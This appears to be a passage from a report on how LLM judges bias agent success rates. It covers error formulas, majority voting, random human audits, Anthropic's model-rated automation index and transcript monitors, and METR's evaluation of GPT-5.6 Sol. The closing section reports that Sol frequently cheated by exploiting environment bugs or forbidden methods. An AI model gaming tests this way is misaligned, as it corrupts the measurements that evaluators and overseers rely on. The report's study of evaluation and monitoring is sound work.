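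The experiment capped answers at 2,048 tokens, so it did not involve long outputs. People could read 100 such answers in a few hours and see what had gone wrong. Checking 100 agent logs of TRAIL's average length, 287,000 tokens, would mean reading almost 29 million tokens. Reasoning judges take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run them as to train the generator, and judges that compared pairs made training take about six times as long.

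### Error rates measured on other transcripts

The standard correction for a judge's errors fails when its sensitivity and specificity are different on the new agent's transcripts. Ameur and colleagues worked out exactly how wrong the result will be. The derivation needs five quantities:

- θ is the agent's true success rate.
- s0 and t0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the transcripts that experts labelled for calibration.
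- s* and t* are its sensitivity and specificity on this agent's transcripts.

The judge accepts a share s* of the successes and a share 1 − t* of the failures, so its overall acceptance rate is:

p = θs* + (1 − θ)(1 − t*)

The evaluator does not know s* and t*, and puts s0 and t0 into the correction instead:

corrected rate = (p + t0 − 1) / (s0 + t0 − 1)

Substituting the expression for p and subtracting θ leaves the bias:

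bias = [θ(s* − s0) + (1 − θ)(t0 − t*)] / (s0 + t0 − 1)

The first term is negative if the judge misses more successes than it did in calibration, which makes the agent look worse than it is. Accepting more failures than in calibration makes the second term positive and the agent look better than it is. The denominator is below one for any imperfect judge, so the correction magnifies both errors.

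Suppose a judge has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in calibration. Agent A's runs are short, like the calibration runs. Agent B is better, but its runs are long, and the judge recognises only 55% of its successes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 60% |
| Judge's sensitivity on its runs | 85% | 55% |
| Judge's specificity on its runs | 90% | 90% |
| Share of runs the judge accepts | 47.5% | 37% |
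| Rate after correction | 50% | 36% |

Agent B's bias is 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.85) / 0.75, or −24 points, so the evaluator ranks it below agent A. Two agents swap order whenever the difference between their biases exceeds the true gap between them. The gap here is 10 points, so the order reverses once the judge's sensitivity on agent B's runs drops below 72.5%. Testing the agents on more tasks would not help, because the estimate for agent B would converge to 36%.

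The two terms can also cancel. If the judge's specificity on agent B's runs fell to 45% as well, the corrected rate would be exactly 60%, even though the judge would be no better than random. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are sound, and a developer who used those verdicts to select training data would get a poor selection.

Three judges' sensitivity fell far enough on AgentRewardBench's longest runs that 55% is not a pessimistic figure. The same analysis also calibrated each judge on all the agents except one, then corrected the success rate of the agent left out. Biases in the corrected rates ranged from +9.7 to −18.6 points. Any new agent is likewise missing from the calibration data, and judges can lose accuracy on a newer generator's answers even when the questions stay the same.

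### What repeated verdicts change

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts raises a judge's accuracy only on transcripts it usually judges correctly, and even then it may not reduce the bias. The bias depends on how much the judge's accuracy differs between the calibration runs and the new agent's runs, and voting can widen that difference. The table continues the example with agent B's corrected rate when the evaluator also uses the vote in calibration. Agent B's true rate is still 60%.

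| Sensitivity of one verdict on agent B's successes | One verdict | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 51.5% |
| 55% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| 45% | 28.0% | 26.2% | 24.8% |

When sensitivity on the long runs is 70%, a vote over five verdicts is enough to put agent B back above agent A. At 55%, a vote over three verdicts raises sensitivity to 57% on the long runs but from 85% to 94% on the short runs, and the corrected rate does not change. At 45%, each extra pair of verdicts makes the result worse.

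Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume independent verdicts. If the transcript omits the page that would prove success, the judge lacks that evidence every time, so its verdicts will tend to be wrong together.

Different judges are a better source of independent errors. Ameur and colleagues prove that the success rate can be calculated from the pattern of agreement among three judges, without human labels, if the judges' errors are independent and each judge does better than chance. Two judges are not enough. But the public data they cite showed clear dependence between judges, two of which used the same underlying model. In a simulation with mild dependence, the three-judge method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the dependence increased.

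### Audits of randomly chosen runs

Another repair is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each type of transcript. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 types, one for each combination of four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. With 600 expert labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs belonged to types with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. The average error was 18.8 points, and with 4,800 labels it was still 7.7 points.

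If experts have labelled no transcripts of a certain type, the evaluator can justify only a range for the success rate, because the data don't determine a single value. In one simulated example, the range was 44.5% to 64.5% and the true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge was as accurate on long runs as on short ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the new agent's own runs. An estimator from medical statistics, augmented inverse-probability weighting, combines these checks with the judge's verdicts:

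estimate = average over all runs of [m + (R / φ)(Y − m)]

For each run, m is the predicted chance that it succeeded, calculated from the judge's verdict and the transcript's properties. R is 1 if a person checks the run and 0 if not, φ is the probability that a person checks it, and Y is the person's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The formula divides by φ because each checked run also represents similar runs that nobody checked, so at a 10% audit rate, one checked run counts for ten.

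If the evaluator predicts a 36% chance of success for each of 1,000 runs by agent B, the initial estimate of the agent's success rate is 36%. People then check 100 of the runs at random and find about 60 successes, 24 more than predicted. Because they checked one run in ten, this difference scales to about 240 more successes across all 1,000 runs, which raises the estimate to about 60%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are completely wrong, provided that each run's chance of being checked is known and its own human label is never used to predict its outcome.

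A weak judge makes an audited estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the prediction m is the same for every run, the judge contributes nothing, and the estimate is as precise as the 100 human labels alone, with a standard error of 4.9 points. Fitting m to the judge's verdicts lowers the standard error to 4.4 points, as if people had checked about 123 runs. A judge that kept its 85% sensitivity on long runs would lower it to 3.5 points, equivalent to 196 human labels.

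People can check some kinds of runs more often than others. The most efficient rule makes φ, the probability that a person checks a run, proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the run's predicted chance of success. Under this rule, people check a run with a 50% predicted chance about 2.3 times as often as one with a 95% chance. Every run must have a nonzero probability of being checked. In the simulations, uniform sampling had only 7.7% more variance than the best possible rule, so a simple random sample is nearly as efficient.

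The main test used four simulated agents and 250 repetitions. Ameur and colleagues gave the ordinary correction the judge's exact error rates on the calibration runs, so any remaining bias came from applying those rates to other agents. That bias reached 24.5 points for the worst-affected agent, and the correction never put the agents in the right order. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. In the separate simulation with 48 types of transcript, checking 12% of the new agent's runs kept the average error at about 2 points.

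These data are semi-synthetic, and the method has not yet been tested on real agents and live LLM judges. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the simulation, but it requires the human verdicts to be right. If experts overlook a tenth of agent B's successes and make no other mistakes, the audit will put B's success rate at 54%, however many runs they check.

### What an audit costs

Such labels are slow to obtain and less reliable when outputs are long, as Hwang and colleagues found with research reports. OSWorld-Pro's detailed labels took five to 20 hours per task. At that rate, auditing 12% of 1,000 tasks would take 600 to 2,400 hours, though a simple verdict on success should be much quicker than labelling every step.

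An evaluator can also waste an audit by checking the interval after each batch and stopping as soon as the result seems decisive. A standard 95% interval is valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated it after every run, up to 3,000 runs, it contained the true value at every check in only 54% of simulated audits. Their alternative interval, which allows continuous checking, did so in 99.5% of the audits but was wider on average.

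An evaluator who can't afford an audit can publish a range of ranks for each agent, and claim that one agent is better than another only when their ranges of possible success rates don't overlap. In the example above, agents A and B would be tied until someone checked the judge on long runs.

### An automation index rated by models

Developers of frontier models now publish figures based on such verdicts. In September 2026, Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI collaborates with people and does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put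 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% at AL3 or above.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Nobody has shown that the ratings are wrong, and the February figure of less than 1% gives some reassurance. If little of the work was really at AL4 then, the models can't have mistakenly rated more than about 1% of the lower-level work as AL4. At the same error rate in August, such mistakes would account for at most one of the 26 percentage points.

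However, the rater's error rate may have changed. By August the records described different and probably longer tasks, which is the situation Ameur and colleagues' formula covers. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which Slack messages may only partly record. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, so reclassifying one in ten of those items as AL4 would change the headline figure by more than six points.

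People who know the projects could rate a random sample of records to show how large the error is. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to its employees' access. Those evaluators could draw the sample.

Human ratings would need checking too. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys (METR, 2026).

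In November, METR published its own analysis of Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. The finding is consistent with Claude doing more of the research, but it doesn't show whether 26% is the right share.

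Anthropic also uses models to monitor its agents. Mint reports that one system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Sending people the worst cases is a sensible way to find problems, but measuring how often the first filter misses them requires a random sample of unflagged transcripts, and a large one if misses are rare. If people read 300 unflagged transcripts and found no problems, the true rate of problems among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 1%.

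### Success rates on longer tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, raises a related difficulty. Anthropic (2026) estimated how often Claude succeeds by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts of real conversations. The estimated success rate was lower for tasks that would take a person longer.

A judge that misses more successes in long conversations would produce the same pattern. If the true success rate stayed at 60% while the judge's sensitivity fell from 85% to 55%, the reported rate would drop from 55% to 37%. A judge that too readily accepted claims of success would instead hide a real decline. Anthropic points out that its result resembles those of prominent tests of long tasks, so probably much of the decline is real. Its size is less certain, and checking it would require people to judge long private conversations without the users' context.

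### One set of runs, three results

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on verdicts about a few long runs. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The estimate depends on how METR scores those runs:

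| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every model's runs.

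The estimates are so far apart partly because the suite has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR fits a curve of success against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, a model that completes 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 10 hours, and one that completes 60% has a horizon of 26 hours. The gap between 40% and 60% is about six of the 31 tasks, so six verdicts could make that difference. A model that completes 90% would have a horizon of about 200 hours, a projection far beyond the lengths of the tasks.

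Leaving out the doubtful runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The remaining runs are also not a random sample, since a model may cheat most on the tasks it can't otherwise complete. If so, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set, and the measured horizon is too long.

The three estimates apply different rules to the same runs that METR identified as cheating. They don't test whether METR identified the right runs, so this case doesn't demonstrate a grader failure. Even the 11.3-hour estimate would be too high if METR missed some cheating, and it would be too low if METR flagged legitimate runs. METR instead used benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.
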